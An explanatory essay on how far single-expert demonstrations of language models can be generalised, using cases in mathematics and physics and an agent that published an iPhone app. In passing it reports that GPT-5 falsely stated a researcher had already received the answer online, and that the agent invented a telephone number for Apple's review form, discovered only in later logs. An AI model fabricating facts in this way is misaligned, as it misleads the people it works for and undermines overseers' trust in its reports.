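# Generalising from one expert's guided demonstration of a language model's capability

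## What a single-expert demonstration is, with one example

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to typed requests, called prompts. A single-expert demonstration is a published account of one expert guiding such a program to a stated outcome over one or more sessions. It is a common form of evidence about what these programs can do. A session is one continuous conversation, from the first prompt to the last reply. The expert chooses the task, writes the prompts and judges the replies. Most of the well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 are in mathematics and physics, where other specialists can check the outcome.

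*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) is an early example of the form. In it, Sébastien Bubeck, Varun Chandrasekaran, Ronen Eldan and colleagues reported on tasks they had given GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They called the work "early experiments" in the subtitle, presenting it as exploration rather than measurement.

### Demonstrations, benchmarks and trials

Two other methods produce most of the remaining evidence. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, often hundreds of them, that a program scores using an answer key or a test. Every model attempts the same tasks, so their percentage scores can be compared. But someone has to choose the tasks in advance and know how to recognise a right answer, so benchmarks can't cover a good deal of research. In a controlled trial, the organisers recruit many users, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, and compare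 the average results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ in skill or enthusiasm from those who do not.

A demonstration has one principal user, no comparison group and usually no scoring rule written down beforehand. It is therefore much better evidence that a model can do something than of how often it does. Some designs fall between a demonstration and a benchmark. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants one week to have their models solve ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had chosen questions unlikely to appear in the training data. The tasks were fixed, as in a benchmark, but the amount of human involvement varied among entrants.

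Experts' accounts matter more when benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models solve nearly every task. The scores then no longer separate a good model from a better one, and harder tasks take time to write. An expert can go straight to a question that nobody has answered. They can also tell a routine argument from a new one, or notice that a supposed discovery has been in the literature for decades, which an automatic score would not show. Relying on an expert is also a weakness, because one person's taste decides what to try, what counts as impressive and what to publish.

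### Why the same prompt can give different replies

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the program computes a probability for every possible next token, and most chat products then pick one partly at random. Each pick becomes part of the text that determines later probabilities, so an unusual pick early on can affect the rest of the reply. A run is one execution of a fixed prompt or procedure. Because of this randomness, two runs of the same prompt can diverge in the first sentence and reach different answers. Models that write out long working before they answer have more points at which their runs can diverge.

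Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one run out of five. A user who tries once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. But if ten users each try once, the chance that at least one of them sees a success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, and the users who see a success are the most likely to write about it.

Results vary partly by chance, but also with elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Elicitation includes the wording of the prompt, the documents supplied, the time allowed and the choice of software. One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future* advises readers to consider the model together with the app they use to reach it and the harness, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out longer work. Versions can also differ greatly. In a test that asked several models to simulate a growing town, only GPT-5.5 Pro produced a town that evolved,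 while the others generated replacement buildings over time. A failure with one version, in one app, after one hurried prompt is therefore weak evidence about the best the technology can do.

Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on his work with GPT-5 on a question in quantum complexity theory. Aaronson saw that a reply was wrong, told the model how he knew, and got a better one, and a few more rounds like this followed. He compared the exchange to working with a graduate student. His corrections are an example of guidance, which means everything the expert adds after stating the task: hints, corrections, warm-up problems, the choice among replies, and the decision to continue or stop. Some guidance only brings out what the model could already do, but when it supplies an idea the model lacked, part of the achievement belongs to the expert. Aaronson thought the model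 could help someone who was stuck but otherwise knew what they were doing.

### Gowers and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

The British mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, published a fuller case on 8 May 2026 in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026). He looked for problems in combinatorics papers, where authors often introduce a new quantity and raise more questions about it than they have time to pursue. Some of those questions are therefore probably not very hard. Gowers took his from *Diversity, equity, and inclusion for problems in additive number theory* (2026), the text of a talk by Melvyn Nathanson that lists eleven numbered problems.

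The problems concern sumsets. The sumset of a set of integers contains every sum of two members, including a member added to itself. For example, {0, 1, 2} has the sumset {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, while {0, 1, 3} has the sumset {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6}. The h-fold sumset contains every sum of h members.

A set of k integers can have as few as 2k − 1 two-fold sums, if its members are evenly spaced, and as many as k(k + 1)/2, if no two sums coincide. Every size in between also occurs. Nathanson had shown that one can produce all these sizes with integers no larger than 2^k − 1, and he asked whether smaller integers would do. The model returned a construction in which the largest integer grows only like k². For k = 20, Nathanson's bound is about a million, while the new one is some constant multiple of 400. Gowers called the quadratic growth clearly best possible. It can't be slower because k(k + 1)/2 different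 sums have to fit between 0 and twice the largest integer.

The model made the improvement by replacing one component of Nathanson's argument. As Gowers reads it, the argument combines an evenly spaced set, one extra number and a Sidon set, which is a set whose two-fold sums are all different. The Sidon set in Nathanson's argument is made of powers of 2. Mathematicians already knew of Sidon sets with much smaller members, and the model used one of those. Gowers added that the substitution looks obvious only after one rewrites Nathanson's proof in these terms, and that it is very hard to say whether the model had done so.

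He next asked about sums of two different members, which the model handled without trouble, and then about h-fold sums for any h. For the h-fold sums, the model could build on *Possible Sizes of Sumsets* (2025) by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rajagopal had worked out which sizes occur when k is large, using a construction whose integers grow exponentially with k. The task was to tighten that construction. The table lists the main requests in order, with the time the model spent on each before replying.

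| Request | Time | Result | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the bound for two-fold sums | 17 min 5 s | Quadratic bound | Gowers, from the write-up |
| Write this up as a preprint | 2 min 23 s | Short paper | Gowers |
| Improve the bound for h-fold sums | 16 min 41 s | Exponential in k^α, for any α above 1/2 | Rajagopal, from the write-up |
| Write this up | 47 min 39 s | Preprint | Rajagopal thought it looked correct |
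| Try for a polynomial bound | 13 min 33 s | Favourable forecast, with some technical statements unverified | Nobody yet |
| Check those statements | 9 min 12 s | Check completed | The model itself |
| Write this up | 31 min 40 s | Preprint with polynomial bound | Rajagopal: almost certainly correct |

The five requests about h-fold sums took just under two hours in total, including about 79 minutes for the two write-ups. Gowers did not check the general proofs. He sent the first preprint to Nathanson, who forwarded it to Rajagopal, and Rajagopal judged both the first and second preprints.

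Rajagopal considered the model's intermediate bound a routine modification of his own work, but he found the move from an exponential to a polynomial bound quite impressive. Under an exponential bound, the permitted size of the integers is multiplied by a fixed factor with each additional member of the set, whereas under a polynomial bound the set has to double in size for a comparable increase.

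Rajagopal explains in the post that some components of his sets were geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which four copies of one term add up to the next. These coincidences reduce the number of distinct sums by a controlled amount, which let him reach the sizes he wanted, but the terms grow exponentially. The model instead started with fairly small integers u₁, u₂, and so on, chosen so that their sums produce no accidental coincidences, and then included 4u₁, 4u₂, and so on as well. This deliberately creates the wanted coincidences, about half as many as in the geometric series, and keeps every integer polynomial in size. Rajagopal wrote that he would have been proud to find the idea after a week or two, and that as far as he could tell it was completely original. Most of the rest of the proof follows his paper closely.

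Rajagopal himself extracted an explicit bound from the model's construction, k^(10h³) for sufficiently large k. With h = 3 the exponent is 270, so this formula drops below Nathanson's exponential bound only when k reaches several hundred. Gowers judged the work to be at the level of a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD. He considered it a non-trivial extension that relied very heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. The editorial introduction to *Possible Sizes of Sumsets* in the journal *Discrete Analysis* divides the credit similarly.

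### "My mathematical input was zero"

Gowers wrote in the post that "my mathematical input was zero" and that he had done nothing clever with the prompts. As evidence he mentioned an obstacle in the general problem that he still did not know how to get round. (Rajagopal later explained to him that the real difficulty lay elsewhere, in the number of parameters the construction needs.)

Rajagopal's guest section of the same post includes details missing from Gowers's list of steps. After seeing that the geometric series made his integers so large, he asked the model, "through Tim", whether other sets had similar sumset sizes but contained only numbers of polynomial size. He had no idea whether such sets existed or how to begin constructing them.

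Both statements can be true, since Gowers spoke for himself and the question was Rajagopal's. But the question was a good one, because it identified the component that caused the exponential growth and specified what a replacement would have to do. The model's new idea answers exactly that question. How much the question helped depends on what the model had already proposed. After the first improvement, both the model and Rajagopal had speculated about how to reach a polynomial bound, so the model may already have been working towards the same idea. Gowers summarised his prompts without reproducing them, and his numbered steps do not show when the model received Rajagopal's question or how it was worded.

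Later descriptions of the session differ on this point. In the published version of his paper, Rajagopal credits the bound to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "with light prompting from Timothy Gowers and the author". The headline of The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* ends with "zero human help", a much stronger claim than Gowers had made. "Light prompting" seems the most accurate of the three, though a reader cannot tell how light it was without seeing the prompts.

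### Whether the result carries over

Gowers was unsure how far his experience applied beyond combinatorics, where work tends to start with a question and reason back from it. In other areas, mathematicians more often start with related ideas and explore where they lead. This requires them to tell interesting observations from dull ones, and he was unsure how well a language model would do this. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Paul Erdős's problems, similarly told Physics World that AI did much better in some types of mathematics than in others and, to his knowledge, had done nothing interesting in category theory.

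Gowers also expected his comments to go out of date within months, and in one respect they have. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of preprints with claimed solutions to open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they cover most broad areas of mathematics. It adds that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. If most of the results hold, combinatorics is not a special case for problem solving. The doubt about reasoning forwards remains, because somebody had already posed each of the problems.

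### What a reader would still need to know

Generalising from the Gowers session requires knowing what the people contributed, how many other attempts there were, and whether another expert would have got the same result. Rajagopal's question is the most visible contribution, but Gowers also knew where to find open problems that were probably not too hard. He continued after a first improvement that many users would have accepted, and he got the preprint to the person best able to judge it, who then became a participant.

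Gowers only hints in the post at his other attempts. He put "a selection" of Nathanson's problems to the model and reported on two of the eleven, Problem 1 and the bound in Problem 7. He did not say whether he had tried the rest. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns against inferring success rates from such stories, because people seldom report failures. Gowers is more forthcoming than most. In May he mentioned other recent collaborations in which language models had been useful without contributing game-changing ideas. In August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), he described discussing open problems with the later 5.6 Pro. The model repeatedly offered to reduce his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising "until it has happened five times" with no obvious progress.

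Whether another expert would have got the same result depends partly on access, which is a small obstacle because OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Pro available to Pro, Business and Enterprise users of ChatGPT. Skill is harder to assess. Gowers thinks that people who have solved difficult problems are likely to be significantly better at solving problems with the help of AI. But professionals' experiences with language models vary. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) wrote in August that some of his interactions with language models had become a net benefit to his mathematical understanding that year, but that the effect was still relatively small. He and Gowers were working on different problems, so the contrast could come from the mathematician, the field or chance, and we can't tell which from two separate accounts.

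## Stating the claim the demonstration is meant to support

Gowers's success and Pixton's modest gains would conflict only if both were evidence about the same claim. "The model can do research mathematics" is too vague to settle whether they are. It could mean that the model once solved a research problem, or that most mathematicians can expect it to solve theirs. A little notation distinguishes such readings.

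Let p(m, t, e, b) be the probability that an attempt ends in a verified success when expert e uses model m on task t within budget b. The term m includes the app and any other software around the model. The budget covers the model's running time and cost, and the expert's hours. A success is verified when someone able to judge the outcome has checked it. A demonstration reports one success at one setting of m, t, e and b, and readers often draw conclusions about other settings.

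### Six claims

| Claim | In the notation | What one success adds | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: the model can produce the outcome under some conditions | p(m, t, e, b) is not negligible for at least one e and b | Nearly all the evidence | Checks on the outcome itself |
| Reliability on this task | p(m, t, e, b) is high for the same t, e and b | A weak lower bound | Repeated runs |
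| Generality over tasks | The average of p over a defined set of tasks is high | One task, chosen by the expert | Tasks sampled from the set |
| Generality over experts | The average of p over a defined group of users is high | One user, usually a skilled one | Other users with the same task |
| Autonomy: the model would have got there without guidance | p(m, t, e₀, b) is high, where e₀ states the task and does nothing more | Little, unless the expert did only that | Runs without guidance |
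| Gain over what the expert would have done alone | p(m, t, e, b) is higher than p(0, t, e, b), where 0 means no model | One side of a comparison | Attempts without the model |

The existence claim needs the words "not negligible" because p is almost never exactly zero. A program that ignored the prompt and picked every token at random would still have some chance of producing any given proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a given 3,000-token proof is 1 in 10^15,000, which nobody would call an ability. One success is very strong evidence against a probability this small, so a demonstration can come close to settling an existence claim by itself.

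Reliability and both kinds of generality are rate claims. They concern the share of attempts that succeed, but differ in what changes between attempts. Generality over tasks is the hardest to infer from a demonstration, because experts look for problems they expect the model to do well on, as Gowers did. The success rate also depends on which tasks are counted, and "open problems in combinatorics" is a far wider set than "questions that an author raised in passing and didn't pursue".

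Gain is hard to measure because an expert who has solved a problem with the model can't then attempt it without the model as if for the first time. The comparison therefore has to cover several experts or several tasks, with random assignment of who uses the model for which task. If the experts would have succeeded anyway, the gain may be in time saved, and then success rates with and without the model will hardly differ.

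Suppose an expert solves some problem in 50% of attempts with the model and in 45% of equally long attempts without it. A first-year student with the model succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the unguided model succeeds in 2%. The existence claim is then true, but the autonomy claim is false for most purposes. The model raises the expert's success rate by five percentage points, and few students could repeat the result. If the expert published one of the successes, the account might look just the same as it would if the student and the unguided model also succeeded half the time.

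### One success in one attempt

Suppose an expert fixes the task, the budget and the criterion for success, makes a single attempt, and succeeds. If the true success rate were 5%, this would happen one time in twenty, and at a lower rate it would happen less often. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate is therefore 5%. Someone who always states a bound of 5% after a success and 0% after a failure will be wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate. There is no useful upper bound, because a model that never fails would also succeed on a single attempt.

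A Bayesian calculation gives a higher figure. Someone who first considered every success rate between 0 and 100% equally likely would be 95% sure, after one success, that the rate was above √0.05, or about 22%. But that starting assumption implies a 50% chance of success before the attempt, which is generous for an unsolved problem.

Both figures apply only to the particular m, t, e and b. They also assume that the expert would have reported a failure. Unreported attempts lower the bound quickly.

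Few published demonstrations meet these conditions, but one case study in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) comes close. Seven of the paper's fourteen authors, including Bubeck, list OpenAI as an affiliation.

On 20 August 2025 Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper concerns how large the steps can be while guaranteeing that each decrease is no bigger than the one before. The first version proved this guarantee for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change, and showed that it can fail above 1.75/L. A second version proved the guarantee up to 1.75/L. Bubeck asked the model to improve the first version's condition, and after 17 minutes and 35 seconds it returned a proof for step sizes up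 to 1.5/L. He checked the proof, found it correct, and inspected the model's reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web, where it could have found the second version.

Bubeck writes that this was his first experiment of the kind and that he tried no other paper. The model produced an improvement, as prompted, but did not rederive the second version, which was Bubeck's stated test. The experiment is therefore one success or one failure in one attempt, depending on the criterion. One failure in one attempt gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 95% on the success rate, which is as weak as the lower bound after one success.

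On gain, he estimates that some experts could have found the improvement in hours and most would have needed a few days. The demonstration did not measure how long experts would take without the model, so this is one informed person's guess, made after he had seen the answer.

### Correctness, fidelity and novelty

Even an existence claim requires the outcome to be correct and to answer the question as its author intended. If the claim is that the model found something new, the outcome must also be absent from the literature. Erdős's problems have been a public test of these requirements, because Bloom's website gives each problem a status and a discussion page. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. Bubeck and colleagues explain that "open" there means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution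 and failed to find one.

Problem 728 shows why fidelity needs a separate check. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a proof that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, wrote in Lean. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the website's wording was vague at the time and Erdős's intended meaning was unclear, so someone had to decide which statement was worth proving. A forum participant with a record of finding earlier solutions then searched for one and found nothing. The write-up therefore describes the problem as the first that an AI system solved autonomously with no known earlier solution, but notes that one may still turn up.

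*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397, by contrast, turned out to be a question from the 2012 test China used to select its International Mathematical Olympiad team. The proof could still be correct, but it could not support a claim that the model had settled an open question.

Sometimes what a model has achieved is finding an existing proof. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked GPT-5 to search for solutions to every problem listed as open on the Erdős problems website, and it found published solutions to ten of them. It found the solution to Problem 339 on the first query, from a screenshot of the web page. The solution to Problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, with most of the work in an earlier paper in German. These are good demonstrations of literature search, but a reader who hears only that GPT-5 "solved"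 ten Erdős problems will take them as evidence that it can produce new proofs.

Rediscovery is common enough to affect any count. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallies a community wiki of AI work on the problems and lists 24 that AI worked on with little human involvement and for which somebody later found comparable literature. It also describes a study in which researchers counted 13 problems as addressed, of which eight already had solutions in the literature and five had solutions that seemed new. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys AI-assisted papers on open problems across mathematics. It presents its collection as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, with an explicit caveat that it is not a definitive count of problems solved.

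The clique-avoiding codes case, which Bubeck and colleagues include as a cautionary tale, shows how a demonstration can pass the other checks and fail on novelty. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question that had interested them for years. A graph on n points joins some pairs of them with lines, called edges. A clique is a group of two or more points with every pair joined. A parity check is a list of possible edges, of which a graph may contain only an even number. The question was how many parity checks it takes to make every clique violate at least one.

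For three points, one check that lists all three edges is enough. A single edge breaks the rule because 1 is odd, and the full triangle breaks it because 3 is odd. One check fails for four points because it must list every edge to catch the single edges, and the clique on all four points then obeys the rule, since it has six edges and 6 is even.

GPT-5 quickly produced an argument that about n checks suffice, then gave a series of faulty proofs that substantially fewer would not be enough. At one point its output included the false statement that one of the two researchers had asked the question on a website and received the answer n. When the researchers challenged another faulty argument, the model gave a correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary.

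The proof represents a group of points by n variables, each equal to 1 if the point is in the group and 0 if not. Each check becomes a quadratic equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where only odd and even matter. A further linear equation limits the groups to those of even size. By the Chevalley–Warning theorem, if the number of variables exceeds the sum of the equations' degrees, the number of solutions is even. The empty group is always a solution, so there must be another, which is a clique that satisfies every rule. With r checks the degrees add up to 2r + 1, so r is too small whenever 2r + 1 is less than n.

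Guruswami and Gopalan later found, without the model, a construction that uses exactly this number of checks. That gave them an exact answer, with half of the proof from GPT-5. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's half matched his proof exactly.

The report interprets the result as GPT-5 reproducing Alon's proof without recognising its source. That seems likely, though the model could also have reached a standard theorem independently. On other attempts it set up the same kind of equations and derived weaker results, which fits either partial memory or incomplete reasoning. GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper in response to a fresh query, but the researchers ran that query only after they knew of the paper. A similar query at the start would have taken them a few minutes.

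Novelty matters here for two reasons that are easily confused. A known result adds nothing to mathematics, and a model that has seen the proof may be recalling it. Bubeck deliberately used a known result, but his experiment is still useful evidence because he chose a paper too recent to be in the training data and checked whether the model had searched the web.

### The case for small samples

One success supports little beyond the claim that a capability exists, but Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that evaluators should not ignore demonstrations and run only benchmarks. They study agents, which are language models running in software that lets them act over many steps, for example by writing files and filling in web forms. They define an open-world evaluation as a long, messy, realistic task, or a handful of them,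 that people assess by closely studying what the agent did. Human help is permitted. An expert's demonstration is similar, except that the expert takes part throughout.

They think benchmarks overstate capability because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Some platforms for running benchmarks are also used for training. Test questions leak into training data, and benchmark tasks leave out the ambiguity of real work. Software maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

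Benchmarks can understate capability too. An agent that could do a task may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, and in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks nobody steps in to solve it. Cost also limits what a benchmark can include. An experiment in which Anthropic's Claude built a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, cost about $20,000, and nobody will repeat that hundreds of times. They argue mainly that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. To find out the best an agent can do, it makes more sense to give it ample resources on one task and remove incidental obstacles. What is possible today under favourable conditions may soon be widespread, so a success gives institutions time to prepare.

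Their project, CRUX, began with such a test, which the essay version, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, describes. The team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on the App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the steps around it, such as signing the app, posting a privacy policy and getting through Apple's review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, with its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, GitHub and Apple's developer service. The team spent about eight hours on the set-up and did two dry runs that stopped before Apple's submission and review steps. They also told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count unnecessary requests for help.

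The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes. Approval took ten days, and the app went live. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's requirements or faults in the set-up, including a crash that required a restart. The fifth, which was avoidable, happened because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The agent also invented a telephone number for Apple's review form, which the team discovered only when they later checked the logs. The exercise cost about $1,000. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

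The team had set publication in the App Store as its criterion, so this run is one success in one full attempt, and the 5% bound applies. If the criterion had been publication without avoidable help, the same run would have been a failure. The existence claim is well supported, and the autonomy claim nearly so. The run provides little evidence of generality over tasks, since the app was simple and Apple's reviewers raised no objections for the agent to answer. Because a spammer does not need every submission to succeed, the result was still enough for Kapoor and colleagues to warn Apple, four weeks before publishing, that spammers might soon submit apps in bulk.

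Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. Other groups can't reproduce such a run exactly, and with so few runs, the variation between them may exceed the difference between two agents, so the method can't rank models. A single success may show that a task is feasible, but it is weak evidence about how a typical attempt would go. Judging the outcome takes expertise, and a log can be too long for anyone to read in full. Human help makes it hard to separate what the agent did from what people did. The internet also changes, so an agent that succeeds next year may have found this year's solution online.

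Their reporting rules address some of these problems:

- State what the test measures and what a success would imply. Readers disagreed sharply over the compiler, partly because some took it as a test of sustained work and others as a test of usable software.
- Record when, why and how people intervened.
- Analyse the logs and release them so that others can check the analysis.
- Monitor the agent while it works, since a later reading may miss something like the false telephone number.
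- Hold dry runs to find faults in the set-up before the real attempt.
- Report the cost, and where possible the success rate for a given budget.

An expert who works in a chat window can follow most of these rules with almost no extra work. Stating what the test measures takes no extra work, and it would have settled whether Bubeck's experiment succeeded.

### Capability as reliable success

Others reserve the word "capability" for something that a single success can't establish. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, not the outcome of any single item. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability of a correct answer to each question. If the probability is below a tiny value ε, the question is out of the model's reach. If it is at least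 some larger value δ, the model can solve the question reliably, and in between, the model sometimes gets it right. The threshold δ is meant to separate a stable capability from a lucky guess.

In the notation above, the threshold δ concerns reliability on one task, while a stable pattern across similar items is a form of generality over tasks. One success in one attempt is enough to reject a very small ε, but it can't establish a δ of, say, 80%, because the lower bound on the success rate is only 5%.

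Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Ability can't be the same thing as success on one occasion, since a good archer sometimes misses and a bad one sometimes hits the target. One traditional answer, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore, is that a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. To apply this to a language model, we can replace trying with a behavioural test. If a model is adding two numbers, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does. A model that has memorised the answer, or is following an instruction to print it, will fail one of these tests. On this account, a model has an ability if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task.

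This account combines parts of both views. It allows the evaluator to look for the most favourable conditions, as Kapoor and colleagues do, so a failure with a poor prompt does not count against the model. But the model must succeed reliably across variants of the task under those conditions, and success by coincidence or recall does not count.

On the clique-avoiding codes problem, someone interested in the best case can conclude that GPT-5 can produce a correct proof of the lower bound when experts keep challenging it. This holds even though Alon proved the bound first. Someone who requires reliability would point to the weaker results on other attempts and withhold judgement. The conditional account adds a test that could distinguish recall from reasoning. The first step is to rename the points as people and the edges as friendships, which should leave the proof intact. The second is to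 change the mathematics, for instance by requiring the number of edges to be a multiple of three instead of even, and check whether the model adapts the argument correctly or repeats Alon's. The published account includes no such variants, so it can't establish that GPT-5 has a general ability to prove results of this kind.

The two views therefore answer different questions, and which one matters depends partly on how easily answers can be checked. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, which is unreliable by any ordinary standard. If attempts are independent and a computer can recognise a success, the probability of at least one success in 150 attempts is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. The system as a whole is then reliable if the number of attempts, b, is large enough. This is realistic for a proof in Lean, once someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one.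 It doesn't help a doctor asking about a patient if there is no way to tell which of the 150 answers are right.

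## Reading the transcript for what the expert contributed

An expert who picks the one right answer out of 150 has done part of the work, but the answer alone won't show how much. The transcript, the complete record of the prompts and visible replies in a session, is mainly useful for assessing the autonomy claim. It seldom proves that claim, because few published sessions have a user who only stated the task. But a reader who goes through the prompts one at a time and asks what each one added can see how far the expert went beyond stating the task.

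### Coding the prompts

Social scientists call this kind of reading "coding". They sort each passage of a text into one of several categories they defined in advance. Seven categories cover most of what experts do in a session.

| Code | What the expert adds | Effect on the autonomy claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | The question, its definitions and the criterion for success | None, if it contains only these |
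| Neutral request to continue | More time, and nothing about the answer | Small, because a script could send it |
| Error report | The fact that a reply is wrong, and perhaps where or why | Small for a bare verdict, larger with an explanation |
| Hint | A method, a theorem, a simpler problem or the expected form of the answer | Large, because the model may not have found it alone |
| Partial solution | A step of the answer itself | The claim fails for that step |
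| Choice among replies | Which direction to pursue, or which answer to publish | Small if an automatic check could have made the choice, otherwise large |
| Decision to stop | The judgement that an answer is finished or an approach has failed | As for a choice among replies |

The coding itself takes six steps:

1. Number the prompts and split any that do more than one job.
2. Code each part by the information it adds, whatever its tone. "Are you sure?" is an error report if the expert sends it only after wrong replies.
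3. For each hint or partial solution, search the model's earlier replies for the same idea. If it appeared there first, recode the prompt as a choice among replies.
4. Note whether the expert already knew the answer, which makes good hints and good choices much easier.
5. Find the reply in which the decisive idea first appears, and list every code before it. Later guidance affects the finished proof more than the discovery.
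6. Ask a second specialist to code the transcript independently, and publish the passages on which the two disagree.

In *Accelerating mathematical research with language models*, Salim (2025) describes a proof he worked on with GPT-5 Pro and publishes the chat. The start of the chat shows why prompts need to be split. In a few lines, he doubts a step in an earlier argument (an error report), proposes a simpler construction and states the formula he expects it to give (two hints), and asks for a reference or a proof (a task statement).

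The wording of a task can also hint at the answer. A model asked to "prove that" a statement holds can infer that it is true, while "prove or disprove" leaves the question open. The cleanest way to avoid such hints is to copy the question from an outside source. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system with separate components for generating, checking and revising solutions. For the First Proof challenge, the team pasted in the organisers' questions verbatim.

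A neutral request to continue can be simple encouragement. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI obtained a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks, from GPT-5.6 Sol after telling the model not to give up. That instruction contains no mathematics, but it may lengthen the attempt, so it should be counted as part of the budget. Anyone claiming that the model worked autonomously should say that the prompt included it.

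Requests like this stop being neutral when the expert sends them only after bad replies, because each one then indicates that the previous reply was bad. A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information, but a long series of bare rejections can amount to substantial guidance. Twelve verdicts could in principle single out one approach among 2^12, or 4,096.

It is often hard to tell from a summary whether an expert gave a hint or a partial solution. In *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a system called AIM on a problem in homogenization, which replaces a material full of tiny inclusions with a uniform one that behaves the same way on a large scale. AIM had relied on the unproved claim that the slopes of the solution to an auxiliary equation stay bounded. They write in their overview that the expert suggested three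 mathematical tools, giving only their definitions and no outline of a proof. AIM then proved the claim using one of these tools, Schauder theory.

The paper later prints the Schauder theory material that the team gave AIM. This material includes a chain of lemmas adapted to this type of equation, and another of the team's prompts supplies part of a derivation. The overview describes hints, but much of the printed material is a partial solution. The two passages may refer to different attempts, since the team made several. Even so, a reader who saw only the overview would think that AIM had done more of the work alone than it did.

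### Lupsasca's black-hole symmetries

A short session by Alexandru Lupsasca, a physicist affiliated with Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, is a good one to practise on. Bubeck and colleagues include it among their case studies. Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro about an equation for waves that don't change with time around a rotating black hole:

∂ᵣ(Δ ∂ᵣψ) + ∂ₓ((1 − x²) ∂ₓψ) = 0, where Δ = r² − 2Mr + a².

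Here r measures distance, x is the cosine of the angle from the axis of rotation, M is the black hole's mass and a describes its spin. Lupsasca wanted the equation's Lie point symmetries, the continuous transformations of the variables that turn every solution into another solution. These symmetries help explain why a steady tidal pull does not deform a black hole. He had recently found three non-trivial ones himself, in work the model had no access to.

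| Session | What Lupsasca did | Thinking time | Reply | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Asked for the symmetries of the black-hole equation | 5 min 13 s | Only trivial ones exist (wrong) | Task statement |
| First | Gave up on the session | | | Decision to stop |
| Second | Asked for the symmetries of the same equation in flat space | 10 min 27 s | Correct | Hint |
| Second | Asked about the black-hole equation again | 18 min 9 s | Correct | Task statement |
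| Second | Accepted the answer | | | Decision to stop |

Every prompt in the table is a plain question, so a reader who judged by tone would find no guidance. The flat-space question is still a hint, because Lupsasca chose it knowing how it related to the black-hole problem. He describes it as a simpler problem with the same symmetry structure. In fact, the change of coordinates ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)), z = (r − M)x turns the black-hole equation into the flat-space equation. Anyone who has solved the flat problem and finds this substitution can translate the symmetries directly. The model still had to find it or reach the answer another way, and Lupsasca mentions a change of coordinates as one of several possible explanations.

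His decision to abandon the first session may have mattered just as much. The model's reply that there was nothing to find was wrong. Lupsasca writes that discovering the symmetries had surprised him, so a physicist who hadn't discovered them might well have accepted the reply. The table codes this as a decision to stop, but it also required knowing that the reply was wrong. The new session began without the old conversation, so it contained no report of the error.

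Lupsasca concludes that the warm-up mattered and that the model appears to have needed it, but one failure without it and one success with it can't show this. If the warm-up had no effect and the model solved the problem in half of all runs, a failure followed by a success would still happen 25% of the time. With a success rate of 20%, it would happen 16% of the time. The second attempt also had more than three times as much thinking time, though the warm-up could have caused that. Only repeated runs with and without the warm-up could distinguish these explanations.

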